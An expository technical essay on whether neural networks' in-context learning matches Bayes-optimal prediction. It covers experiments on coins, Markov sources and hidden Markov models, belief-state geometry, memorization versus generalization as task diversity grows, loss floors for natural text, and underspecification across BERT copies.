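Language models can pick up a task from a few examples in their input, with no change to their weights, which is called in-context learning. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish". Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed that this ability comes from ordinary next-word prediction. In their account, each training document has a hidden "concept", such as the usual order of facts in a short biography, and a network can predict the document better by inferring the concept. It can infer a concept from the examples in a prompt in the same way.

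Prompts differ from ordinary training text. Biographies don't normally jump from one person's nationality to another person's name, so the jumps in a prompt are misleading evidence. Xie and colleagues proved that a perfect predictor of the training distribution still finds the right concept, given enough examples, if the evidence within each example outweighs the error from the jumps. Suppose each example favors the right concept over a rival by a factor of ten, and each jump favors the rival by at most a factor of three. The odds for the right concept then more than triple with every example. If they start even, they exceed 100,000 to 1 after ten examples.

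Xie and colleagues also trained networks on about 10 million symbols of artificial text with five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, except when the training text had only one concept or the prompts used concepts absent from training. A Bayesian predictor would also do poorly on new concepts, because its prior assigns them zero probability.

Other results are harder to reconcile with this account. Reordering four examples in a prompt could change accuracy by 10 to 40 percent. A 12-layer transformer with a loss of 1.33 on new text answered 81 percent of the longest prompts correctly, while a recurrent network with a slightly higher loss of 1.35 answered 96 percent. Performance on prompts hardly affects the loss because prompts are so unlike the training text. Two networks can therefore be about equally close to the optimum in training but differ considerably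 when people use them. However, the experiments measured accuracy, which doesn't by itself show how close a network's probabilities are to the Bayesian ones.

### Comparing a transformer with the exact optimum

*Learning Source Structure*, by Meir Feder and Ruediger Urbanke (October 2026), compares small networks with the best possible predictor for their training data, which it calls "informed Bayes". This predictor is given the family of sources and the prior used in training, but it has to infer the parameters of each new sequence from the symbols. Feder and Urbanke measured regret, a predictor's expected extra loss per symbol compared with a predictor that is given the exact parameters. Informed Bayes has some regret itself, so the gap between its regret and the network's shows how far the network is from optimal.

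One small transformer was trained on flips from coins with biases of 0.2 and 0.8, and another of the same design was trained on flips from coins with biases spread evenly from 0 to 1. Both then forecast the same flips from coins with a bias of 0.2 or 0.8. Over 256 forecasts, the first network's total loss was 2.293 bits lower than the second's, close to the 2.290-bit difference between the Bayesian predictors for the two training distributions. Only the training coins differed, so they caused the difference in behavior.

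The other sources had up to 64 symbols, with the chances for each symbol depending on the one before it. Feder and Urbanke designed these sources so that what follows one symbol is informative about what follows another:

- **Product sources.** Each symbol stands for a pair, as if it were a letter printed in a color. The next letter depends only on the current letter, and the next color only on the current color. A predictor that uses this has to learn two 8-by-8 tables of probabilities, while one that ignores it has to learn a 64-by-64 table.
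- **Shared-base sources.** Some symbols are common and others rare throughout a sequence, whatever came before. A control version has no such shared preferences.
- **Pooled sources.** Each sequence comes from one of three families (product, shared-base or the control), and the network has to work out which.

When the symbols always stood for the same pairs, a two-layer transformer was within 0.009 bits of informed Bayes after 1,024 symbols. The gap was larger earlier in the sequence, up to 0.124 bits. With pooled sources, four-layer transformers were within 0.006 bits after four symbols.

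### A pattern that two layers missed

Feder and Urbanke made the product source harder by hiding the pairs. They gave each of the 16 combinations of two letters and eight colors a label, and reassigned the labels for every sequence. Informed Bayes averages over all 259,459,200 possible assignments, counting those that differ only in the names of the letters or colors as the same. The table gives the regret after 1,024 symbols for two training runs of each network.

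| Predictor | Training sequences | Regret in run 1 (bits) | Regret in run 2 (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers | 6.4 million | 0.143 | 0.134 |
| Two layers | 25.6 million | 0.128 | 0.120 |
| Four layers | 6.4 million | 0.109 | 0.075 |
| Four layers | 25.6 million | 0.107 | 0.056 |
| Eight layers | 25.6 million | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Bayes, ignoring the pairs | none | 0.124 | 0.124 |
| Informed Bayes | none | 0.038 | 0.038 |

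The two-layer networks did about as well as a Bayesian predictor that ignores the pairs. A prediction of their regret from the objective and the data would have been off by a factor of about three and a half. Four times as much training helped them only a little. The four-layer networks, which were also wider, did better even with the original amount of training. The eight-layer networks nearly reached the optimum by the end of a sequence, but after 256 symbols, when the evidence about the pairs is still incomplete, their gap from the optimum was 0.022 to 0.025 bits.

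Feder and Urbanke suggest that a network has to do this calculation in stages. It first has to count what follows each label, then compare the counts to find which labels share a letter or a color, and then make a forecast. This would explain the need for more layers, but they didn't look inside the networks to check.

The four-layer results also pose a problem for objective-based prediction. The two runs had the same objective, data source and architecture, and differed only in their random seeds, but one ended with almost twice the regret of the other.

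### Four predictions beyond the learning curve

A network that closely matches informed Bayes on ordinary sequences might still differ from it in unfamiliar conditions. Feder and Urbanke therefore calculated what informed Bayes would predict in four further tests and compared this with the predictions of trained transformers, whose weights they kept fixed.

**Shuffled labels.** They trained a transformer on product sources with fixed pairs and then scrambled the 64 labels. Informed Bayes continues to read each label as the letter and color it stood for in training. It keeps fitting two separate tables to data that no longer divide that way, so its regret never falls to zero. It approaches

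H(U′ | U) + H(V′ | V) − H(U′, V′ | U, V),

where U and V are the letter and color read from the current label, U′ and V′ are the next ones, and H is the uncertainty left about the items before the bar when those after it are known. The expression measures the information lost by treating letters and colors separately.

For the more predictable of two kinds of source, this limit was 2.237 bits. After 1,024 symbols, the transformer's regret was 2.309 bits and informed Bayes's regret on the same sequences was 2.299 bits, a difference of 0.010 bits. This comparison is fairer than comparing the transformer with the limit, because informed Bayes hadn't reached the limit by then either. A predictor that learned the full 64-by-64 table could eventually get its loss down to 3.1 bits per symbol, whereas informed Bayes stays above 5.3 bits, not much better than the 6 bits of a blind guess. The transformer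 therefore failed badly, by almost exactly the predicted amount. This match is strong evidence because the proof about log loss doesn't apply to sequences from outside the training distribution.

In the change-of-source test, one or both of the tables changed after 256 symbols, with no signal to the predictor. For informed Bayes, changing both adds exactly twice as much regret as changing one, because the letters and colors contribute separately. Changing one table added 0.173 bits to the transformer's regret after 1,024 symbols, so changing both should have added 0.345 bits (twice the unrounded figure), and it added 0.350. This test is weaker than it looks, because the 0.345 comes from doubling the transformer's own result. As Feder and Urbanke note, any predictor that treated letters and colors separately and in the same way would pass, so the result shows that the network kept the two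 separate but not that it was Bayesian.

When a symbol appears for the first time, the sequence so far contains no example of what follows it. In shared-base sources, the rest of the sequence still shows which symbols are common. After 64 symbols in one such condition, informed Bayes had a loss 0.799 bits below that of a uniform forecast, and the transformer's loss was 0.793 bits below. A transformer trained on the control sources, where this information is useless, stayed within about 0.0005 bits of the uniform forecast. A simple predictor based on overall symbol counts had a loss 0.211 bits above that of informed Bayes in the condition where the simple predictor did worst, compared with 0.012 bits above for the transformer.

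If a symbol has appeared before, a predictor can raise the probability of whatever followed it last time. To measure how much a transformer gains from the order of symbols, Feder and Urbanke trained an identical transformer on the same sequences with the order shuffled. In one condition where order matters, the gain after 64 symbols was 0.263 bits, compared with 0.262 for informed Bayes. Where order is irrelevant, looking for patterns in it should make predictions slightly worse, and it did. But after 32 symbols the harm was about twice as large for the transformers (0.061 to 0.067 bits) as for informed Bayes (0.031 bits).

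In a further check with coins, the network matched informed Bayes less closely. The network trained on biases of 0.2 and 0.8 received flips from a coin of bias 0.4. Informed Bayes converged on a bias of 0.2 and ended with a regret of 0.151 bits, while the network's regret was 0.130 bits. When a coin switched from 0.2 to 0.8 after 128 flips, the two differed by as much as 0.17 bits during the sequence. This is probably because training almost never produced such sequences. In 256 flips, a coin of bias 0.2 gives about 51 heads and a coin of bias 0.4 gives about 102, so errors on sequences with about 102 heads added almost nothing to the network's training loss.

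These results all concern artificial sources and transformers with at most 26 million weights. Feder and Urbanke also warn that matching the loss of informed Bayes doesn't show that a network calculates probabilities for the possible sources.

### Is there a Bayesian calculation inside?

Mikulik and colleagues tried to translate between the internal states of their networks and those of the optimal predictor. When they translated a network's state into the Bayesian state and computed the output from that, the result nearly matched the network's own output. The reverse translation didn't always work. They suspect this is because the networks keep distinctions that the optimal predictor drops. For example, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give the same counts, so they lead to the same Bayesian state, but a network may store them differently because nothing in its objective rewards merging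 them.

In the slot-machine tasks, the states of untrained networks often matched the Bayesian states about as well as those of trained networks did, so a close match alone doesn't show that training produced it. A large random network tends to enter a different state for each history, and a flexible enough mapping can recover almost anything about the history from that state. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) sensibly includes an untrained transformer for comparison.

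Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) tested a more specific prediction in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. They used hidden Markov models, which move randomly among hidden states and emit symbols along the way. Their main example, Mess3, has three hidden states, each with its own symbol. At each step, it stays in the same state with 90 percent probability and moves to each of the others with 5 percent probability. It then emits its current state's symbol 85 percent of the time and each of the other two symbols 7.5 percent of the time.

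An optimal predictor must track the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far. These probabilities are called a belief state. After one A, they are 85 percent for A's state and 7.5 percent for each of the others. If a B follows, they become about 36 percent for A's state, 59 percent for B's and 5 percent for the third. The three probabilities add up to 1, so each belief state is a point in a triangle, and the points that possible sequences lead to form a fractal.

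Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on Mess3 and recorded the 64 numbers in its final layer for every possible input. They used linear regression to look for a two-dimensional projection of those numbers that matched the belief states, and found the fractal. It emerged gradually during training. When they fitted the regression on 20 percent of the data, the fractal also appeared in the rest, but it collapsed when they shuffled which belief state was paired with which input.

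However, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* that in Mess3 the belief state and the forecast of the next symbol contain the same information in linearly equivalent forms. A network that stored only its forecast of the next symbol would therefore produce the same fractal. Shai and colleagues' other process repeatedly emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 only if the first two differ. Many of its 36 belief states give the same forecast for the next bit but different forecasts for later ones, so it can help show whether a network stores belief states or only next-bit forecasts. The distances between the network's internal states matched the distances between belief states closely (an R² of 0.95) and the distances between next-bit forecasts poorly (0.31). Although the loss scores only the next bit, a network that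 dropped the distinctions between those belief states would make worse forecasts a few bits later.

The objective doesn't determine how a network stores this information, though. A hand-built transformer solves the three-bit process perfectly even though its belief states are not arranged linearly. The linear arrangement in trained transformers is therefore a discovery about training that nobody could have derived from the optimum alone.

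### Changing the beliefs

A network may not use a quantity that can be read from it, and Shai and colleagues acknowledged that they hadn't tested for Bayesian updating directly. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) tested whether the same Mess3 network uses its belief states. They altered its internal numbers to represent a different belief and checked whether its forecast changed as Bayes' rule implies.

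Altering the network along the directions found by ordinary regression hardly changed its forecasts. Ordinary regression can put huge weights on directions in which the internal numbers barely vary, and these gave very accurate readings of the belief but had almost no effect on the output. When Emneby and colleagues added a penalty on large weights, the new directions gave less accurate readings, but altering the network along them moved its forecasts almost exactly as Bayes' rule implies. The error was about a hundredth of what it had been, and nearly as low as for directions chosen for their effect on the output. So the network does use this information, but ordinary regression had found the wrong directions. Because the example was Mess3, the test can't show whether the network uses the belief or the forecast.

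Other causal tests gave similar results. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) examines a transformer that tracks separate beliefs about two interacting agents. Replacing one of these beliefs inside the network moved its forecast about 98 percent of the way to the one a Bayesian predictor would make with the new belief. Results from partial replacements suggest that the network learned a general relationship between beliefs and forecasts instead of memorizing cases. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) points out that earlier studies examined networks only on cases included in their training, and tests networks on new contexts.

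It is less clear how a transformer arrives at these beliefs. Bayes' rule updates a belief one symbol at a time, but a transformer combines all the earlier symbols at once through a mechanism called attention. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) interprets attention as moving information around within the space of beliefs until the right arrangement builds up. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025), disabling one attention unit in the first layer did far more damage than disabling any other, which suggests that later steps depend on it. That paper's transformer matched the Bayesian uncertainty almost perfectly on sequences of 20 symbols, the training length. On sequences of up to 50 symbols, its error grew smoothly with no jump after the twentieth, which is more like a general procedure gradually losing accuracy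 than a set of memorized answers.

Balcells and colleagues looked for belief states in six openly available language models by prompting them with 20,000 symbols from each of 40 hidden Markov models. The language models had never been trained on such processes, and the 40 were chosen partly because the language models predicted them well. Linear regression recovered the belief states with an R² between 0.83 and 0.99, and replacing a belief with an unrelated one made the forecasts much worse. Yet the language model they studied most closely typically forecast only as accurately as a predictor that uses the last three to five symbols. In most cases, they could extract better forecasts from a language model's internal layers than the model produced.

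## Can behavior be predicted when training stops short of the optimum?

The two-layer transformers that missed the hidden letter-and-color pairs fell well short of the best predictor for their training data, and nobody could have predicted by how much from the objective alone. But some shortfalls follow a regular pattern. In one pattern that puzzled researchers in 2023, networks did slightly worse than the best predictor for their training data on the tasks they trained on, but much better than that predictor on new tasks.

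### Few tasks or many

Suppose a researcher draws two coins from a population whose biases are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then generates each training sequence by flipping one of them. If their biases are 0.2 and 0.8, the loss-optimal predictor gives heads a probability of 0.80 after ten heads in a row. If the researcher draws a million coins instead, that probability is about 0.92, because a million coins are almost indistinguishable from the even spread. But the loss-optimal predictor always treats the coins in the training set as the only ones that exist, however many there are.

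Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers in this kind of situation. Each task had eight fixed coefficients, and an output was the sum of eight input numbers, each multiplied by its coefficient, plus random noise. The network saw up to 16 examples from one task and had to predict each output from its input and the earlier examples. The training program drew a fixed set of tasks at the start, with coefficients from a bell curve, and made new examples from those tasks throughout training. The objective was to minimize the squared error.

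In a version with one input, two sensible predictors can give very different answers. Suppose the training set contains only two tasks, with slopes of −1 and 2, and the noise has a variance of 0.25. The network is then given four examples, each with an input of 1 and an output of 1. A Bayesian predictor that allows only the two training slopes assigns 2 a probability e²⁴ (about 26 billion) times that of −1, so it predicts an output of 2 for the next input of 1. A Bayesian predictor that allows any slope from the bell curve, a method called ridge regression, estimates the slope as 4 / (4 + 0.25), or 0.94. If the true slope is 1, ridge regression is nearly right and the first predictor is badly wrong, but the first predictor has the lower loss on the two training tasks.

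With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformers behaved like the first predictor, doing as well as possible on the training tasks and poorly on new ones. As the number of tasks grew further, they approached ridge regression much faster than the loss-optimal predictor did. This deviation from the optimum raised their training loss above the minimum, but it allowed them to solve new tasks.

### Was it only a lack of training?

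More training does not always move a network toward the loss-optimal predictor. Raventós and colleagues found that showing networks more examples of each task did so when there were fewer than about 16,000 to 33,000 tasks. Above that threshold, more examples of the same tasks moved the networks closer to ridge regression. If the networks were only underfitting because thousands of tasks take time to learn, the extra examples should have moved them toward the loss-optimal predictor there too.

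They also trained smaller networks, whose threshold was between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, for four times as long, and the threshold didn't change. Below it, a network typically approached ridge regression for a while and then turned away. With up to about 1,000 tasks, the training time before this turn grew roughly as the number of tasks to the power 0.47. On that trend, a network with 4,096 tasks should turn away after less than twice as much training as one with 1,024, but it hadn't done so by the end of the longest run.

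Raventós and colleagues tested whether the results could be explained by the transformers storing the training tasks imprecisely. They blurred the loss-optimal predictor's knowledge of each training task, choosing the amount of blur that worked best on new tasks. The transformers still did better on new tasks than this blurred predictor. The researchers concluded that Bayesian inference over the training tasks couldn't fully explain the results, and that something about how the networks learn led them to a different solution.

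These are good reasons to doubt that the networks were merely slow, but a finite run can't show what a network would eventually do. Memorizing the tasks would still have lowered the training loss slightly.

### Trading loss against complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain the pattern by applying Anderson's rational analysis to the training process itself. They treat a network as a learner choosing between two candidate predictors:

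- **The memorizing predictor** is Bayesian and assumes that only the training tasks exist.
- **The generalizing predictor** is also Bayesian, but assumes that any task could occur from the distribution that supplied the training tasks.

The memorizing predictor fits the training data better, but it must store a list of every task. A learner that prefers simple solutions should therefore start with the generalizing predictor and switch only when the evidence for memorizing outweighs the extra complexity. This resembles resource-rational analysis, with the learner limited by its preference for simplicity and its slow learning.

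The formula gives η, the natural logarithm of the odds of the memorizing predictor against the generalizing one:

η = γ N^(1−α) ΔL − ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β).

The first term is the evidence for memorizing. N is the number of training steps, and ΔL is the generalizing predictor's average loss on training sequences minus the memorizing predictor's. The constant γ converts training into evidence. An ideal learner would gain evidence in proportion to N, but networks use their data less efficiently. The gap between their loss and its final value typically shrinks as N^(−α), and the sum of this gap over N steps grows as N^(1−α).

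The second term is the penalty for complexity. K_M and K_G are the complexities of the memorizing and generalizing predictors, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that carries out each one. Nobody can compute that length exactly, so Wurgaft and colleagues wrote each predictor as a short program, compressed it together with any data it needed, and used the smallest compressed size. The exponent β adjusts how heavily a network penalizes complexity. If β were 1, a predictor that needed ten more bits would start out 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times less probable. (The evidence that networks do favor simple solutions is a separate matter.)

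The network's forecast is then a weighted average of the two predictors' forecasts, with weight 1 / (1 + e^(−η)) on the memorizing predictor and the rest on the generalizing predictor. The weights depend on N and on D, the number of training tasks. Raising D shifts weight toward the generalizing predictor, because the list of tasks gets longer, which increases K_M, and the two predictors become more alike, which reduces ΔL.

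### When a network would switch

In an invented case, the whole complexity term is 20, the evidence rate γΔL is 0.1, and the exponent 1 − α is 0.5. The odds are then even when 0.1 × √N = 20, at 40,000 steps. If the complexity term doubles to 40, √N must also double, so the switch comes at 160,000 steps.

| Training steps | Weight on memorizing, gap of 20 | Weight on memorizing, gap of 40 |
|---|---|---|
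| 10,000 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 30,000 | 6% | under 0.01% |
| 40,000 | 50% | under 0.01% |
| 50,000 | 91% | under 0.01% |
| 100,000 | over 99.99% | 0.02% |
| 160,000 | over 99.99% | 50% |
| 200,000 | over 99.99% | 99% |

A network with a gap of 20 would handle new tasks well for most of its first 30,000 steps and then lose the ability fairly quickly, even though its training loss improved throughout. Researchers call this transient generalization, and they had observed it in real networks before Wurgaft and colleagues proposed the formula. If every run stopped at 100,000 steps, a network with a gap of 20 would be memorizing and one with a gap of 40 would be generalizing. In this example, the apparent threshold in the number of tasks depends entirely on when training stopped.

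The general formula for the switching time is

N* = [ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β) / (γΔL)]^(1/(1−α)).

Adding tasks usually widens the gap in the numerator and lowers the evidence rate, ΔL, in the denominator. If the gap doubled to 40 and ΔL halved to 0.05, the network would switch at 640,000 steps instead of 40,000. If ΔL became tiny, the network might never switch in any affordable training run.

### How well the formula fits

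Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on three kinds of problem. The first was regression. The second, called balls and urns, extends the coin example to between 8 and 16 outcomes, and its generalizing predictor is a version of Laplace's rule. In the third, the network had to label an item that also appeared, with different noise, among the labeled examples in its input. It could do this by copying the label from the input or by remembering the labels from training.

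For each problem, they tested 72 combinations of internal layer size, input length and number of dimensions. For each combination, they did 11 training runs with between 4 and 4,096 tasks and examined the networks at many points in training. They fitted α, β and γ separately for each combination, using 80 percent of the conditions and keeping the rest for testing.

The formula closely matched the networks' forecasts in both the fitted and held-out conditions. The mean R² was 0.97 in regression (1 would be a perfect match), the mean rank correlation was 0.97 in balls and urns, and the mean agreement was 0.92 in the labeling problem. Removing any of the three constants worsened the fit. Without β, the formula penalized complexity far too heavily, and without α, it predicted that networks would memorize much earlier than they did.

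The formula also led to new predictions:

- **The approach to memorizing should slow down.** A network's position between the two predictors should follow an S-shaped curve when plotted against N^(1−α), and it did.
- **The change should be fastest near even odds.** It was, both as training went on and as the number of tasks varied.
- **The switching time should grow faster than the number of tasks.** It did, in runs of up to 10 million steps, but the last two observed switches departed from the predicted curve because the networks were moving toward memorizing more slowly than the formula implies.

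The last prediction is the most useful because we can use it to estimate how long a network will keep an ability that its objective doesn't reward. But the formula was least accurate for this prediction at the far end of the range.

Wurgaft and colleagues also dispute the claim that networks trained on enough tasks only become more like ridge regression. In their regression runs with 256 and 512 tasks, the networks got closer to both predictors over 100,000 steps, but approached the memorizing one faster. The team expects that such networks would eventually become less like ridge regression too. This is plausible, but Raventós and colleagues had put the threshold at thousands of tasks or more, in networks of a different design and with noisier data, so a result at 512 tasks doesn't establish what happens at 30,000.

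### Prediction or rescue?

Raventós and colleagues called the behavior of their networks non-Bayesian because it wasn't optimal for the training tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues call the same kind of behavior approximately Bayesian, assuming inefficient use of data and a preference for simplicity. In their view, the right question is which assumptions make it Bayesian.

This is close to the adjusting of priors that Bowers and Davis objected to, so calling the formula "Bayesian" explains very little here, and we should judge it by its predictions instead.

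The data constrain this model much more tightly than they did the models Bowers and Davis criticized. In the faint-spot task, any of three adjustments could explain a single cutoff, whereas here three constants must account for a network's forecasts across hundreds of combinations of training time and number of tasks. An earlier method fitted the mixture of predictors separately in every condition. It would have needed more than 900 numbers for many of the same grids, and it couldn't have predicted a condition it hadn't seen.

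The formula's treatment of the learner's limits is weaker. Compressing a program measures complexity without looking at the network, which is better than assuming a penalty. But α, β and γ are all fitted to the behavior that the formula is supposed to explain. The held-out conditions came from the same grid as the fitted ones, so they show that the formula isn't overfitting, but they don't show that it can predict the behavior of a new kind of network. For example, networks with wider internal layers memorized more, and the formula captured this through a smaller fitted β. Since β fell smoothly with width, a harder test would be to use that trend to predict how networks will behave at a width that hasn't been trained yet.

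Some of the adjustments were clearly made to rescue the formula. In three of the labeling conditions, the formula greatly underpredicted how readily the networks memorized small sets of items, because the two compressed programs were about the same size. Wurgaft and colleagues multiplied the size of the generalizing program by five in those three conditions only, which made the fit good. Their reason was that copying a label may be harder for a transformer than the short program for doing so suggests, but they chose the factor of five after seeing the mismatch.

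Some networks also stopped partway to the memorizing predictor, although the formula predicts that they eventually reach it. Gradually lowering the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the weights, sometimes helped them get there. In regression, this worked with a warm-up of 500 steps but not with one of 5,000. The formula does not explain why the length of the warm-up matters so much.

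The formula can predict when a network will switch only after someone has trained a few networks of the relevant kind and measured their constants. The objective, the training distribution and the untrained network are not yet enough on their own.

### When speed or capacity decides

A race between learning processes could produce a similar switch without a tradeoff between loss and complexity. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found evidence of such a race by looking inside a two-layer transformer.

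The training data came from a fixed set of Markov chains, which are random sequences where the chance of each symbol depends on the one before it. Each chain used the same ten symbols. A network could memorize the chains or generalize to new ones, and in either case it could use how often each symbol appears or how often one symbol follows another, which gives four possible predictors. The best generalizing predictor applies a ten-symbol version of Laplace's rule to the symbols that have followed the current one so far. If 15 of the 20 symbols that followed A were B, the forecast for B after the next A is (15 + 1) / (20 + 10), or 53 percent.

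All the networks began by predicting from overall frequencies, the crudest strategy. With fewer than about 94 chains, they then memorized. With more, they suddenly learned the best generalizing predictor, and many later drifted toward memorizing. Close to 94 chains, the outcome depended on the random starting weights. Some networks learned to generalize quickly, while others with the same data and architecture still hadn't after 50,000 steps.

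Gibson and colleagues tested whether learning speed was responsible. When they slowed the learning of the generalizing mechanism, without changing what the network could compute, the threshold of 94 roughly doubled. When they sped up memorizing by giving the network the identity of the current chain, the threshold rose about tenfold. Slowing one mechanism changes neither predictor's loss nor the compressed size of its program. The loss-complexity formula could be made to fit the result by adjusting the prior, but it wouldn't have predicted it.

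A second threshold seems to depend on what the network can store. For ideal predictors, memorizing with pair frequencies has a lower training loss than the best generalizing predictor, however many chains there are. Gibson and colleagues point out that a real architecture could reverse this order when there are many chains. Each chain has 90 independent probabilities, so 7,000 chains have 630,000, while this transformer has only about 91,000 weights. If the network can store the chains only inaccurately, its version of memorizing may be worse than generalizing, even on the training data.

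The estimated threshold for the reversal is about 7,000 chains. Below it, a network generalizes for a while before its training loss falls below that of the best generalizing predictor. This period grows roughly with the inverse square of the distance from the threshold, so halving the distance roughly quadruples the wait. Nobody has observed a network crossing the threshold because the wait becomes too long, so the estimate comes from extending the curve. A separate estimate, based on the share of chains that networks had memorized, gives about 5,000. In a simplified model of the memorizing mechanism, removing one layer from the part that turns a stored chain into a forecast lowered the threshold by a factor of ten.

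A network may be unable to represent the best predictor for the data, so the relevant optimum is the best predictor it can represent. If two mechanisms compete during training, the one that develops faster can dominate for a long time, even when the other would eventually reach a lower loss.

### The unknown optimum for natural text

All of these studies depended on knowing the optimum. The loss-complexity formula needs the exact forecasts of both predictors, and nobody can write those down for a language model. Raventós and colleagues observed that it isn't even clear how to divide a large collection of text into tasks and count them.

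Nobody knows the lowest possible loss on text, so researchers can't measure how far a language model is from the optimum. With artificial data, they can calculate the entropy of the next symbol and subtract it from the model's loss to get that distance. In text, counting how often each continuation occurs helps only for short passages, because nearly every passage of more than a few dozen words is unique and has just one continuation to count.

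In 1951, Claude Shannon estimated the entropy of English by having people guess the next letter. He put it between 0.6 and 1.0 bits per letter once a reader has seen enough text. In 1990, Wolfgang Hilberg argued that the same data fit a curve that keeps falling toward zero. Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy (2026) still treat the limit as unknown in *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language*.

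Language models have extended Shannon's game to much longer passages. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) measured the loss of four models with up to about 10,000 characters of earlier text. On web pages and Wikipedia, the loss was still falling slowly at the longest contexts, but on poetry it seemed to level off. Three of the models agreed almost perfectly on web text beyond 1,000 characters. That might mean they were all near the optimum, but similar models trained in similar ways could also fall short of it by the same amount. In a model that Scheibner and colleagues trained, predictions from short contexts soon stopped improving as training went on, while those from long contexts improved much more slowly. If a model's training stops too early, its predictions from long contexts probably fall furthest short of the optimum.

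We can't detect the gap from a model's own uncertainty either. Scheibner and colleagues found that, for most of the models, average uncertainty roughly matched loss, and they noted that this can happen even when a model is not close to the true distribution. For example, suppose half of the coins have a bias of 0.2 and half have a bias of 0.8. A predictor that always gives heads a probability of 0.5 has an uncertainty of 1 bit per flip, and its average loss is also 1 bit. But a predictor that infers each coin's bias from its earlier flips can approach a loss of 0.72 bits.

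When researchers can't measure the optimal loss directly, they usually estimate it by training models of increasing size, fitting a curve to their losses, and extrapolating to the level where the curve would flatten.

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) equates the floor of the loss curve with the loss of the Bayesian predictor. But according to *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026), a measured loss equals the entropy only with unlimited data and a model of sufficient capacity, so every point on the curve lies above the floor that the curve is used to estimate.

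Small errors in the measured losses can greatly change the estimated floor. Suppose that three models, each ten times the size of the last, have losses of 1.00, 0.90 and 0.82 bits per character. The second improvement is a fifth smaller than the first, so a power law through these points levels off at 0.50 bits. If the third loss were 0.81 instead, the second improvement would be only a tenth smaller, and the curve would level off at zero. Changing one measurement by 0.01 bits therefore moves the estimated floor by most of the difference between Shannon's and Hilberg's values.

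Researchers choose a working value for the loss floor and check how much depends on it. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) uses an extrapolated floor of 0.593 bits per byte (a byte is roughly one character of English) for forecasts from 512 bytes of context. The best of its reference models, Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2-Base, achieved a loss of 0.638 bits per byte. That is about 0.044 bits above the extrapolated floor, but the gap would be about three times as large if the true floor were 0.5 bits.

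A better model's loss sets a lower limit on how far another model is from the optimum. DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base had a loss of 0.682 bits in the same comparison, so it must be at least 0.044 bits above the optimum. Researchers can also study differences in loss that don't depend on the optimum. Lufkin and colleagues measure how much a model's loss falls when it sees twice as much earlier text. The unknown optimum cancels out when they subtract one loss from the other, so they can measure the gain, but it doesn't show how much further the loss could fall.

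## What decides a network's behavior where its training data are silent?

Even if a network reaches the lowest possible loss, its objective doesn't determine what it will do with inputs unlike any in its training data. Unlike underfitting, this problem doesn't go away with more training on the same data.

### Two functions with the same loss

Let P(x) be the probability of input x in the training distribution, and let ℓ(x, y) be the expected penalty for giving output y to that input. A function f has an expected loss of

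L(f) = Σ P(x) ℓ(x, f(x)),

so the losses of two functions f and g differ by

L(f) − L(g) = Σ P(x) [ℓ(x, f(x)) − ℓ(x, g(x))].

If f and g agree on every input that can occur in training, their losses are equal, however much they differ elsewhere, because the bracket is zero for those inputs and P(x) is zero for all the others. Their losses are also equal on any set of training examples, so collecting more examples from the same source can't distinguish them.

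*Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) illustrates this with a network that learns to tell cats from dogs. Suppose the top-left pixel was red in every training photo. One function labels cats and dogs correctly whatever the pixel's color. Another labels them correctly when the pixel is red but swaps the labels when it is yellow. Both fit the training data perfectly, and a network can represent one almost as easily as the other.

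Twenty new photos can be labeled in 2²⁰ ways, or about a million, and all of them are compatible with a perfect score in training. Averaged over all these labelings, every learning method gets 10 of the 20 right. A network can do better only if its inductive bias suits the world it is in. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) traces this point to Mitchell in 1980 and Wolpert in 1996. Any prediction about unfamiliar inputs therefore needs an assumption about inductive bias. Feder and Urbanke, for example, assumed that their transformer would keep using its training prior on scrambled labels, which its loss didn't require, and from this they correctly predicted how badly it would do.

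Two functions that differ only slightly on the training data are also hard to tell apart. If they differ by ε and the data contain noise with a standard deviation of σ, it takes roughly σ²/ε² examples to tell which is right. If σ is 1 and ε is 0.01, that is roughly 10,000 examples. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* proves that with fewer examples, there is a limit on how often any method can pick the right function, even if it tests both on held-out data. The two functions may still be far apart outside the training range.

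### One hundred copies of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, tested how much this matters for networks trained on ordinary text. They started with BERT, a language model already trained on a large body of text, and trained 100 copies of it to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the starting weights of a small final layer and in the order of the training examples.

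On new sentence pairs from the same source, every copy scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent, and two copies agreed on 93 percent of the labels on average. The researchers then tested the copies on sentence pairs whose shared words are misleading. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor." On pairs like this, where guessing would score 50 percent, the copies scored from 0 to 66 percent.

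Scores were reasonably consistent, though, in five of the test's six main categories. Networks can differ where there is a gap in their training data, but they won't necessarily do so.

The copies that failed had apparently learned to answer "yes" whenever the second sentence reused the words of the first. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work that found these copies and the more successful ones in separate low-loss regions of the space of possible weights. Small random differences in training had apparently sent each copy toward one region or the other.

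### Underspecification

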